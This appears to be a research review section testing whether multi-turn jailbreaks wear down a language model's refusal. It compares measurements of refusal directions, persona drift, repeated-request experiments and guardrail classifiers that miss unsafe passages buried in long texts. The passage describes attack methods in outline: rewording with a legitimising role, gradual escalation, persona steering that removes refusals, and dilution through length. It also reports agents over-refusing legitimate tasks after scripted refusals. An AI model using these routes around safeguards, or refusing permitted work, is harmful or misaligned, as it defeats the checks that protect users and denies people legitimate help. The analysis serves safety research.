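Only a few teams have tracked anything like the refusal signal through a conversation, mostly in small models with public weights. Li and colleagues report the most direct measurements. Their method, STAR, first rewords a harmful request in milder language and sets up a role that makes the request look legitimate. A second model then writes each new message in response to the replies so far. Li and colleagues counted failures in five models but recorded hidden states only in Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. They projected those hidden states onto the refusal direction, using the method of Arditi and colleagues.

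### Most of the fall comes at the first turn

The projections at the model's final layer were:

| Point in the conversation | Projection | Fall since the row above | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, sent alone | 2.35 | | |
| Turn 1 | 0.13 | 2.22 | 94.1% |
| Turn 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 2.1% |
| Turn 3 | −0.0081 | 0.0881 | 3.7% |

Li and colleagues call this fall a monotonic decay, although about 94% of it came in one step. They also write that failure "does not require gradual erosion of the safety boundary". The two statements are compatible, because a monotonic decrease only requires each number to be lower than the last, but the word "decay" suggests a steady decline.

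They also used t-SNE to draw a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, in which the conversation jumps from a region of refusal to a region of compliance and then moves in small steps within it. Because t-SNE keeps similar points together but distorts long distances, the projections are better evidence of a jump than the map is.

This pattern doesn't look much like R being used up by refusals. If the projection were proportional to h × R and h had not changed, R would have dropped from 1 to about 0.06 in a single turn, even though the context contained no refusals.

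Most of the drop may come from how the attacker wrote one message rather than from the conversation. The 2.35 is for the original request, while the 0.13 is for a reworded request with a role attached, and the first turn has no earlier turns that could have lowered the signal.

Li and colleagues' other tests suggest that both the wording and the history matter. On a set of 100 requests, the full method succeeded 94% of the time against this model. Success fell by 17.8 points when they left out the role and by 11.6 points when they left out the rewording. Removing the history, so that the model saw each message alone, lowered success the most, by 25.5 points, but the method still worked almost 70% of the time.

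The procedure may also partly explain the smooth decline over turns 2 and 3. Li and colleagues replaced refusals with harmless stand-ins, and they tried up to three other messages whenever a reply was more guarded than the one before. This tends to remove the more guarded replies from the record, so the decline would probably be less even in an ordinary conversation.

The table's measurements come from the final layer. If the harmfulness and refusal directions are furthest apart in the late layers, as Chua and colleagues found in the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, the fall in the table is mainly a fall in refusal and is little evidence of whether the model still represented the request as harmful. STAR differed most from other attacks around layer 12, where the two directions largely overlap in the newer model, so that difference could reflect a loss of either signal.

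A projection near zero is also normal for harmless conversation. Li and colleagues note that technical discussions and creative writing have low refusal projections, and advise against using a low value alone as an alarm. The simplest reading of 0.13 is that the model processed the message much as it processes ordinary ones.

### One harmless turn changes little

In the *ALTSTEER* test on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests that set off the refusal detector fell only from 93.0% to 89.5% after one harmless exchange, which suggests that the passing of a turn does little by itself to weaken refusal. *ALTSTEER* built a refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, which cancels out most of what harmful requests have in common. The detector counted as active if the cosine between this direction and the hidden state, averaged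 across all layers, was above zero.

The number of requests that set off the detector fell from 94 to 88 in one set of 100, and from 92 to 91 in the other. STAR's first turn, which included a role and new wording, had a far larger effect on a similar model.

The comparison is rough because an on-off detector can't measure partial losses. The average cosine could have halved for every request without changing the count. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that any extra turn seriously weakens refusal.

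### Rearranging the history

Li and colleagues tested whether earlier turns cause compliance by keeping the final request fixed and changing the history before it. Each history was a series of scenes, and every change they tried reduced compliance.

Shuffling the scenes reduced it substantially, on average over three random orders. A shuffled history has the same length and the same number of refusals, so the dilution and simple stock accounts predict little change. The reinterpretation account predicts a larger change if the order of the scenes gave the request its apparent purpose. However, shuffling also makes a story less coherent and changes which scene comes last, so consistency could explain part of the reduction if the model mostly follows its latest replies.

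Compliance also fell when Li and colleagues cut each scene to its first 30% or 50%. This result is less informative because a shorter history contains less of the framing and also less text to dilute the model's attention.

In another test, Li and colleagues kept only the end of the history. The model complied less when they kept the last two scenes than when they kept only the last one. This counts against the dilution explanation, which predicts that more text weakens refusal. They suggest that the middle scenes become noise without the opening that gave them meaning. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

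Inserting a refusal into the conversation history is the most useful test of the resource account. Li and colleagues added one at the beginning, middle or end, and the model complied less in each case. If the account were right, the extra refusal should have lowered the stock and made compliance more likely. The experimenters wrote the refusal themselves, but the result still counts against the account, because a stock that the model computes from its context would fall with any refusal there, whoever wrote it.

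Refusals had the strongest effect when they came late in the history or replaced the first scene. Replacing the first scene also deletes whatever it had set up, so the insertions are a better test of the refusals' own effect.

### The same harmful reply looks more benign

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured something closer to harmfulness, and measured it in the model's reply. They took the final harmful reply from each of five conversations that had escalated gradually, then gave it back to the model with one, two or more of the latest turns in front of it. The reply's wording stayed the same, so any difference in the measurements had to come from the context.

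Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes, which were small classifiers, on the hidden states of harmful and harmless single-turn exchanges. The probes were more than 99% accurate on new single-turn exchanges. On the five conversations, they generally classified less of the reply as harmful as the researchers restored more earlier turns. The sharpest drop usually came between one turn and two. When the researchers replaced the whole history with a blunt statement of the harmful request, the probes classified considerably more of the reply as harmful.

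The researchers also stopped the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies. In some conversations this made the final reply look more harmful. In others it made little difference, probably because most of the influence came from the user's messages.

The reinterpretation account predicts all this, but the evidence has gaps. A last message that refers back to earlier ones makes little sense alone, which might explain the sharp change when the second turn is restored. The comparison also lacks a control that puts unrelated, harmless chat before the same reply, so it can't rule out that probes trained only on single turns tend to classify anything late in a conversation as benign. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect some difference other than harm.

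The practical result is less open to doubt. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers, which is extra training that pushes the hidden states for harmful content far from their usual values, so that the model produces a refusal or nonsense. The defence's developers had reported that it cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated multi-turn attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the defended model, only ten percentage points lower than the 64.2% against the original. These two figures are directly comparable, but the 3.8% comes from different tests.

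Hidden states may follow a different pattern in single-prompt jailbreaks. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that, at the end of the prompt, a jailbroken model's hidden states often resemble those for harmless requests, then drift towards the harmful region as the model writes, much as Chua and colleagues found. In Bullwinkel's conversations, by contrast, the finished reply still looked mostly benign. Perhaps a long lead-in disguises the reply as well as the request, or perhaps the probes measure different things. Finding out would require using the same probe on both kinds of attack.

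### Reading harmfulness and refusal together

Researchers need to measure both the harm signal and the refusal signal at each turn to tell whether a model has reinterpreted a request or has recognised the harm but failed to act on it. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) comes closest to doing this. Husieva and Alvarez ran three automated attack methods on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with up to ten turns per attempt, and recorded hidden states at the end of the user's messages.

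To find a direction for harmfulness, Husieva and Alvarez contrasted the final turns of attacks with those of harmless conversations on matching topics. They scored the direction by its AUC, the chance that a random harmful conversation has a higher projection onto it than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC rose from the early turns to the late ones and was generally highest when the model had the full history. They conclude that multi-turn attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

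If that is right, it is a problem for the reinterpretation account. But the AUC measures how well two groups separate, not how strongly the model represents a request as harmful. Suppose harmful conversations start with projections between 4 and 8, and harmless ones between 2 and 6. If the harmful projections are later between 3 and 4 and the harmless ones between 0 and 2, the groups separate perfectly even though the harmful projections have fallen.

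The AUC could also rise for simpler reasons. Husieva and Alvarez note that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly. A direction built from finished attacks could also pick up the style of a particular attack method. In their tests, directions generally worked better on the method they came from than on the other two.

The study's evidence on refusal is weaker because Husieva and Alvarez used the difference between successful and failed attacks as a proxy for the refusal direction, and an attack can fail for reasons other than refusal. This proxy was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. The weak alignment is consistent with the two signals being distinct, but it doesn't show which one changed as the attacks progressed.

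Resolving the dispute requires measuring both projections for the same request after each turn of a conversation, and nobody seems to have published such measurements.

Harm appears less visible in a different internal signal. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that pairs the user's text with an agreeable opening to a reply. The detector then calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely, without changing them. This calculated change is called a gradient, and harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction.

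Sheta and colleagues compared 537 attack conversations written by people with 2,000 conversations from real chat logs. On Llama 3.1 8B, a detector's AUC was 0.81 when it scored each user message separately and took the highest score. The AUC fell to 0.76 with a sliding window of three messages and to 0.74 with all the user's messages joined together. They attribute the decline to harmless text diluting the harmful part.

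That explanation didn't hold for Qwen2.5 7B. The AUC was 0.56 for separate messages and 0.59 for the whole history, so the order reversed and neither was much better than guessing. Dilution in this study refers to the detector's input, so it doesn't show that the model itself paid less attention to its rules.

Gradual automated attacks were even harder to detect. For 149 successful attacks against Llama, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, when messages were scored separately. It fell to 0.31 when they were scored in three-message windows, so by that measure the attacks usually looked safer than ordinary chat. Sheta and colleagues scored only the user's messages, but in such attacks the harmful content often appears first in the model's replies. If the user never sends a message that looks harmful, there may be no strong refusal signal to wear down.

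This seems to contradict Husieva and Alvarez, who found that harm was easier to detect with more conversation history. But they included the model's replies and built their direction from whole conversations, whereas the gradient detector's reference came from single prompts. The conversation may contain the information even when a detector built from single prompts misses it.

Researchers can also separate recognition of harm from refusal, though more roughly, by reading what a reasoning model writes before it answers. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, Kasu, Lukas and Poppi collected 450 long dialogues with three small reasoning models and labelled the reasoning and the visible reply as safe or unsafe at each of 6,750 turns. In one kind of failure, the model wrote in its reasoning that a reply would break the rules, then gave that reply anyway. In these cases the model evidently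 still recognised the harm.

Kasu and colleagues also found that a model could give an unsafe reply and then repeat it for the rest of the dialogue. This looks more like consistency than depletion, since a gradual loss of resistance wouldn't explain the repetition. But a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to its internal representations, and we can't tell from these labels whether the refusal projection fell before the first unsafe reply.

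### Drift away from the assistant persona

A conversation can also change which character the model is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had each model answer questions as itself and as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. They then subtracted the model's average hidden state when playing the characters from its average when answering as itself, and called the difference the Assistant Axis. A low projection onto this axis means the model is far from its usual persona.

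They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual persona when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, even though the simulated users were not attempting a jailbreak.

Similarly long conversations about code caused little of this drift, so the number of turns can't be the main cause, even though the drift looks a lot like wearing down when plotted turn by turn. Lu and colleagues also tried to predict each reply's position on the axis from the meaning of the user's latest message. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a reply's position depends more on the latest message than on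 where the model was before.

This is evidence against the idea that refusal gradually wears down, but it isn't decisive. Messages in the same conversation tend to resemble one another, and each depends on earlier ones, so a steady influence from the subject and a gradual build-up over the turns could produce similar results. A better test would be to switch abruptly from a long emotional conversation to a coding question and see whether the model returns to its usual position at once.

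Drift does make harmful replies more likely. Lu and colleagues had models play a character while answering an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the second turn. The model's position in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

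They also kept the projection from falling below a set floor while the model ran. In two of the models, this cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on ability tests. The persona is therefore probably a cause of some failures, at least when a prompt is written to change it.

Leaving the assistant persona and losing the refusal signal are different changes. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that the cosine between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis was only −0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.06 in Qwen2.5 7B, so a model could move far along either direction with little change along the other.

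Zhong and Li also built a direction for a compliant persona. Adding it at layer 20 of the Llama model cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56% of the replies were neither refusals nor clear compliance, and many were incoherent. Removing the persona direction at the same layer restored refusals to 96.8%. They take this as their main evidence that the persona blocks refusal late in processing, after the model has determined that it should refuse.

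That evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing a direction at the layer where it was just added mostly undoes the addition. Removing it at layer 18 did nothing, but layer 18 comes before the addition. The other test is more informative. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 left refusals at 2.6%, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%.

If a conversation can create a compliant persona in the same way, a model might stop refusing while still recognising the harm, without its refusal being worn down. Zhong and Li tested single prompts, so it is still unknown whether conversations do this.

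### When the direction itself changes meaning

Most of these measurements use a direction or probe that researchers fitted to single prompts, on the assumption that it still means the same thing ten turns later. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that this assumption can fail badly.

Researchers gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each paired with both possible answers, and found a direction in the model's activations that separated true answers from false ones when nothing else was in the context. They then told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth and added two examples. After those three turns, false answers projected further towards the "true" end than true ones did. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also reversed.

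One explanation is that the direction had always represented the answer the model was expected to give, rather than truth. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction on both normal and reversed conditions, so that it had to track truth in both. They then replayed scripted conversations, including one in which the model comes to claim spiritual powers. General science questions stayed roughly where they were along this direction, but questions about the conversation's subject flipped.

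The model's answers changed in the same selective way. In the conversation about spiritual powers, its accuracy on related questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. When a script had two models argue opposite sides of a question, the representation shifted back and forth with the side the model was arguing. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect.

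These results fit a model that processes a question differently depending on its role in the conversation. A general loss of capacity would also affect unrelated questions, and it would not reverse every time the speaker changed. But Lampinen and colleagues studied truth and ethics, not refusal, and the effect was weaker in a model with 12 billion weights and slight in one with 4 billion. The problem may therefore be smaller in the models with 7 or 8 billion weights that most refusal studies use than in the models most people talk to.

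For refusal, this means that a falling projection has two possible causes. The model may be less inclined to refuse, or it may now represent refusal along a somewhat different direction. Putting harmless requests into the same conversation would help to tell these apart. After turn t, researchers could measure the gap

g_t = r̂ · (μ_t − ν_t)

where μ_t and ν_t are the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests that follow the same t turns. Suppose a harmful request has a projection of 2.35 when sent alone and a harmless one has 0.35, so the gap is 2. If a conversation lowers them to 0.13 and −1.87, the gap is still 2, and the conversation has merely shifted everything along the axis. If the harmless request stays at 0.35, the model no longer separates the two in the usual way along that direction.

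The gap could also shrink because the direction has moved, so researchers would need to fit a new direction from μ_t − ν_t at each turn and compare it with the original. They should also check the original direction's effect on behaviour, because Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing hidden states along a fixed direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. If adding the original refusal direction no longer makes a model refuse at turn ten, the projection onto that direction is a poor measure of refusal at that turn.

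## What an earlier refusal does to the next one

If refusing uses up a limited capacity, each refusal should make the next one weaker. Researchers can test this without access to a model's hidden states. They get a model to refuse something, make a second request, and compare the reply with the one it gives when that request comes first. Jordan ran the most thorough test of this kind in August 2026, on nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

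### A large request, then a smaller one

Jordan adapted the door-in-the-face technique, pairing each large request with a smaller one. Each of the 60 small requests was for one negative opinion about a type of real institution, such as which funeral provider is least honest with bereaved families. The large version was for the model to rank every provider, declare the ranking objectively correct, and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed.

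Every conversation ended with the small request. In one condition, nothing came before it. In the other three, the user first made the large version of the same request, made a large request on an unrelated topic, or asked a harmless factual question about the same type of institution. Jordan ran each combination ten times per model and left the model's first reply in the context. Two models from other companies judged the final reply without seeing the earlier turn, and a reply counted as compliance only if both judged it compliant.

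The table shows how often each model complied when asked directly, and how many percentage points that changed after each kind of first turn.

| Model | Asked directly (%) | After the large version | After an unrelated large request | After a harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | +36.5 | +16.8 | −18.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | +13.7 | +0.3 | −3.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | +25.8 | +10.7 | −6.2 |
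| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | +16.7 | −6.5 | −15.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | −16.0 | −30.5 | −29.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | −15.5 | −23.8 | −17.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | +5.2 | −12.8 | −34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | −23.0 | −25.8 | −24.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | −2.2 | −11.8 | −10.5 |

(Jordan ran the unrelated requests alongside a fresh set of direct ones, so that column has a slightly different baseline.)

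The unrelated request is the best test of the resource account, because the model has just refused something but the second request is not a concession. Compliance rose on only two of the nine models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. It showed no clear change on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 and fell significantly on the other five.

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with the small requests about equally often when asked directly. Asking for the large version first raised Opus 5's compliance rate to 65.8% and lowered Gemini's to 1.7%. Jordan had chosen the requests because Opus 5 sometimes refused them, but measured the direct rate again for the experiment, so an unusual run of refusals during selection can't fully explain Opus 5's increase.

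The last column is odd on any account. Answering one harmless question made all nine models less willing to give the opinion, and the drop was significant on seven. The resource account predicts no change, since the stock starts full, and the consistency account predicts more compliance, if anything. Perhaps a factual opening made an unsupported opinion seem out of place. This affects how such experiments should be run, because if Jordan had used the harmless question as the baseline, the conclusion would have changed on five of the nine models. On Haiku 4.5, for example, the large request would have seemed to raise compliance by 13.5 points instead of lowering it by 16.

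### Could the Opus result be depletion?

Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 behaved as the resource account predicts. The results on other companies' models don't rule out depletion in these two, because companies train their models differently, and some models might have learned to give way after refusing while others learned to hold firm.

But depletion can't explain the whole gain. The related and unrelated conditions used the same 60 large requests equally often, and Opus 5 declined them, at least in part, at almost the same rate (82.7% and 81.0%). It then complied with 65.5% of the small requests when the topic matched and 44.0% when it didn't. If every refusal reduced a stock by the same amount, the two compliance rates would have been the same. All nine models complied more often after the related request than after the unrelated one, and the difference was significant for seven.

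The judges recorded a clean refusal of the large request in only 57.5% of Opus 5's related conversations, and many of the other replies already contained much of the ranking. Opus 5 complied with the small request 42.3% of the time after a clean refusal and at least 97% of the time in the other conversations. Much of the headline figure therefore comes from conversations in which Opus 5 had already started giving opinions and continued.

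Clean refusals tended to occur on the questions Opus 5 was least willing to answer. Compliance after them was still 27 to 34 points higher than when Opus 5 was asked the same questions directly, depending on how the average is weighted. This leaves a gain for the resource account to explain, but a much smaller one than the table suggests.

Jordan's second experiment is harder for the account to explain. It used requests, drawn from ten public test collections, that a given model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. It covered six models and 399 model-request pairs, with one run of each condition. No model's compliance rose significantly after the large version of the same request. The biggest rise was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini, and compliance on Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points. An unrelated refusal lowered compliance on every model that had at least 20 requests in the test. On Opus 5 that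 drop works out to about 17 points, almost exactly the size of the rise in the first experiment.

If refusing drained a general capacity in Opus 5, the model should have complied more after a refusal in both experiments. In the second, its compliance fell. That experiment had only 30 requests for Opus 5, so the fall could be chance, but there was no sign of the predicted rise.

The opinion questions also may not have tested the right kind of refusal. Two AI coders read the models' direct refusals and judged that the models refused 53 of the 60 questions because they would be guessing, and none because answering would be wrong. Becoming more willing to guess about funeral providers doesn't necessarily make a model more willing to help with an attack.

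Depletion also predicts that, in the Opus models, two unrelated refusals should weaken the next one more than a single refusal does, and five should weaken it more than two. Jordan didn't test this. If the first refusal produces the whole effect and later ones add nothing, the cause is something other than depletion.

### Contrast and the scope of a refusal

Jordan suggests that the Opus models show a contrast effect, in which declining an extreme request makes a modest one look reasonable. This is a form of reinterpretation, since the small request hasn't changed but the model now reads it next to a demand to insult anyone who disagrees. A contrast effect would explain why even an unrelated large request helps, and perhaps why large requests helped only with the opinion questions, whose large versions were so extreme.

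The second part of Jordan's explanation is how much the first refusal covers. If a model refuses to rank every funeral provider because no ranking could be objectively correct, it can still give a single pick labelled as an opinion. But a refusal to write working instructions also covers a shorter set of them. Among the refused requests in the public collections that the AI labellers agreed on, Jordan found that about 92% asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or text to send.

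What a request asks for certainly affects whether models refuse it. Jordan had 265 of the refused practical requests rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and asked each one four times in fresh conversations. The models answered 263 of them all four times. If the rewriting had made no difference, we would expect about 29 to be answered that consistently. Jordan didn't test ordinary paraphrases that still asked for something usable, and any rewording might have helped a little, but it is hard to believe that rewording alone explains a gap this large.

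The evidence about scope is weaker. When a model's refusal ended by offering something that covered the smaller request, the odds of that request succeeding were about five times as high. The link disappeared once Jordan accounted for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the large one. Jordan had also predicted that Opus 5 would shift on questions it refused as guesswork but not on those it refused as wrong, but the set had no questions of the second kind, so the prediction went untested.

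Scope also doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped answering. It was given the same pairs of requests, so a single opinion should have fallen outside its refusals too, unless those refusals were much broader. Jordan could test this by planting the same refusal in every model's history, with and without an offer to do something smaller. For now, the explanation fits the results but was mostly worked out after them.

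### Refusals left in the context

In Jordan's main experiment the second request was always milder than the first, but an attacker usually wants what the model has just refused, or something close to it. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) has data on this from six models, all now old. Another model wrote the user's messages and kept each conversation on the same harmful topic for five turns, in seven languages. By the end, 54.7% of the conversations had produced an unsafe reply. Among those in which the model's first reply was a refusal (29% of all conversations), only 6.64% had.

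Singhania and colleagues conclude that an early refusal makes an attack harder because it remains in the context. That may be right, but the 54.7% includes conversations that had already failed at the first turn, which were 30.5% of the total. A conversation that opened with a refusal couldn't be in that group, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

We can roughly correct for this. Of every 100 conversations, 30.5 fail at the first turn, 29 open with a refusal, and 40.5 open with a reply that is neither unsafe nor a refusal. In total, 54.7 fail. Subtracting the 30.5 first-turn failures and the roughly 1.9 failures among conversations that opened with a refusal leaves 22.3 in the third group. So about 55% of that group failed later, compared with 6.64% of those that opened with a refusal, and the gap is as large as before.

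The other problem is selection bias, which recalculating the rates can't correct. Models refuse the most blatant opening requests, and an attacker who starts with a blatant request probably keeps making them. The models refused 49% of opening messages from a public set of direct harmful questions, but only 12% of those that people had written for the study. The models might have given in less often in the refused conversations even without the refusal in the history. The data do show that after refusing once, these models rarely gave in within the next four turns.

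Experiments in which researchers add the refusals themselves avoid the selection problem. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) put one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before a jailbreak attempt. On Vicuna, a small open model of the time, an attack that adds a meaningless string to the request succeeded 60% of the time without the added refusals, 12% with one and 4% with two. Two refusals gave much weaker protection against an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, lowering its success rate only from 59% to 48%.

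Examples of compliance had the opposite effect. As consistency predicts, ten of them raised Vicuna's rate of harmful replies from 1% to 87%, and placing two refusals before those ten lowered it to 56%.

Two refusals might be too few to wear a model down, but Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested up to twenty in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*. They studied seven open models working as agents, able to carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. With no history, the models acted safely on 6% to 83% of 400 harmful requests. After twenty harmful requests with scripted refusals, they acted safely on 90% to 99%. Ordinary completed tasks also made the models safer, so not all of the improvement comes from the refusals, but twenty refusals helped more than twenty ordinary tasks.

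The models also became more likely to refuse legitimate tasks. Llama 3.1 8B refused none of these tasks with an empty history and 14.8% of them after twenty refusals, though Qwen3 30B's refusal rate rose by less than one percentage point. Under the resource account, a model that has already refused twenty times should hardly be able to refuse anything.

On a second set of harmful requests, called AgentHarm, safe behaviour rose in five models after twenty refusals but fell in two, from 74% to 64% in Gemma 4 4B and from 63% to 22% in Qwen3 30B. If refusing had worn Qwen down, its scores should have dropped on both sets of requests, but it acted safely at least 90% of the time after twenty refusals on the first set. Sun and colleagues think the scripted refusals may have confused Qwen because they were unlike its own writing, but nobody seems to have followed up on this guess.

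A defender of the resource account could object that twenty short, similar refusals form a pattern that is very easy to copy. Real refusals in a long argument vary more and often concede something, so they may protect the model less. This objection is stronger than the claim that scripted refusals use up none of the model's resources, which fails for the same reason as it did with the refusals inserted in the STAR study.

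### How repeated asking can look like wearing down

People who have watched a model refuse nine times and then comply may find all this hard to believe. But random sampling alone can produce that sequence. If the model has the same chance p of complying on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05 and n = 10, P is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The model is exactly as likely to refuse the tenth request as the first. About seven in eight of the series that succeed within ten tries include a refusal before the success, so the model appears to have been worn down. People are more likely to save and share those transcripts than transcripts of the 60% of series in which the model refused every time.

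The table compares this with two cases in which a refusal changes the chance of compliance on the next try. Each refusal raises that chance by five percentage points in the second row and halves it in the third.

| Effect of each refusal | Try 1 | Try 5 | Try 10 | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Adds 5 points | 5% | 25% | 50% | 97% |
| Halves the chance | 5% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 10% |

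Even in the last row, where each refusal makes another more likely, ten tries are twice as likely to succeed as one. So a higher success rate over many tries isn't evidence that the model is being worn down. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are between things that can't be compared. Comparing a rate over ten tries with a rate for one try is an easy example.

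A mixture of easy and hard requests can even make the chance of compliance appear to fall. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of complying with half of all harmful requests and never complies with the rest. The average chance on the first try is again 5%. By the tenth try, the average chance among the requests that have not yet succeeded has dropped to 2.8%, although each request's chance has stayed the same.

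The attack data from Singhania and colleagues follow this pattern. For the four larger models, about 26% of conversations failed at the first turn. From the reported growth in the total, I estimate that roughly 12% of the conversations that had not yet failed did so on the second turn, and 5% on the fifth.

If wearing down were the cause, the chance that the model stops refusing would rise from turn to turn, but it fell. This is only weak evidence against the resource account, because the mixture of easy and hard conversations could be hiding a small rise.

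The more refusals vary, the more of the success of repeated asking comes from chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, across many runs of the same prompts, outcomes flipped between refusal and compliance at a rate of 7.8% on the least random setting and 19.4% on a more random one. Jordan took harmless or borderline requests that a model had refused and made each one four more times, in fresh conversations. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the requests got a mixture of refusals and answers. These shares depend heavily on how disagreements among the judges are counted, and more lenient rules put them at 22% to 35%.

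Chance therefore matters most for borderline requests. If a model's probability of complying is practically zero, asking a hundred times won't help unless something else in the conversation changes. Something usually does change, because people rarely repeat themselves word for word. They explain why they are asking or ask for slightly less, which gives the model a different request to evaluate.

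A fair test would compare ten tries in one conversation with ten tries in separate conversations, using the same wording throughout, so that the only difference is the earlier refusals in the context. If refusing wears a model down, tries in the single conversation should succeed more often. If the tries are independent, the success rates should be equal. If refusals make further refusals more likely, tries in separate conversations should succeed more often. Results from Wei's and Sun's teams suggest that refusals do make further refusals more likely for most models. Opus 5 would be the most interesting model to test.

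## Does length alone weaken refusal?

Earlier refusals mostly make later ones more likely, so refusing is unlikely to be what wears a model down. The length of the conversation is a more plausible cause. Attention is probably the closest thing a language model has to a limited resource, and each new message, whatever its topic, takes some of it away from earlier messages.

### How quickly attention thins out

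Suppose one token in the context matters, perhaps the word that makes a request dangerous. It has an attention score of 6 and every other token has a score of 0. With N tokens in total, the important one gets a weight of

a = e^6 / (e^6 + N − 1)

Since e^6 is about 403, this token has as much weight as 403 filler tokens combined. That is a lot in a short message but not in a long conversation. The first column of weights below shows this example, and the other two show how a model could protect the token.

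| Tokens in context | Scores 6 and 0 | Filler scores −3 instead | All scores doubled (12 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.94 |

A model that learns to give filler low scores, or to spread its scores further apart, can therefore keep most of its attention on one token in a very long text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the gap in scores has to grow only with the logarithm of the length. In the example, the gap must grow by about 2.3 points for each tenfold increase in length. Some designs build in this growth, and *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes one that multiplies the scores by log N.

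Even small models can find a fact in a long stretch of neutral filler. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one fact in up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence. A model with only 1.5 billion weights still retrieved it at least 96% of the time, though statements that contradicted the fact reduced retrieval far more at the same length. Liu also measured attention in the parts of the model that focused most on the fact. Performance hardly dropped until the fact's share of that attention fell to about 0.35, roughly half its share in a short text, and then dropped quickly. Filler can therefore dilute attention to a fact for a long time with no visible effect on performance.

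Length may also do harm without diluting attention. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) blocked models from attending to the filler, so it could not draw attention away, and the models still did worse on maths, knowledge and coding questions. Liu objects that blocking filler leaves gaps in the numbering of positions, which do not occur in training. In Liu's retrieval test, blocking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. But Liu also found that 4,000 tokens of visible blank space cut the small model's score on a knowledge test from 59.1% to 36.0%, so some kinds of length clearly do hurt, though none of these tests involved refusal.

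### Safety classifiers miss unsafe text in long documents

Many chat services run a second model, called a safety classifier or guardrail, which labels text as safe or unsafe. The best evidence for dilution comes from these classifiers. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 of them, counting the strict and loose modes of two models separately. They placed short passages already labeled safe or unsafe inside neutral Wikipedia text, making texts of about 250 to 32,000 words.

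On average, the classifiers caught 76% of unsafe passages in the shortest texts and 25% in the longest. Their accuracy on safe passages fell by only about one point, so length mainly made them label unsafe text as safe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe passages that each of five classifiers caught.

| Classifier | 250 words | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
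| PolyGuard | 92 | 89 | 87 | 74 | 50 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 88 | 85 | 80 | 63 | 33 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64 | 47 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| WildGuard | 86 | 76 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

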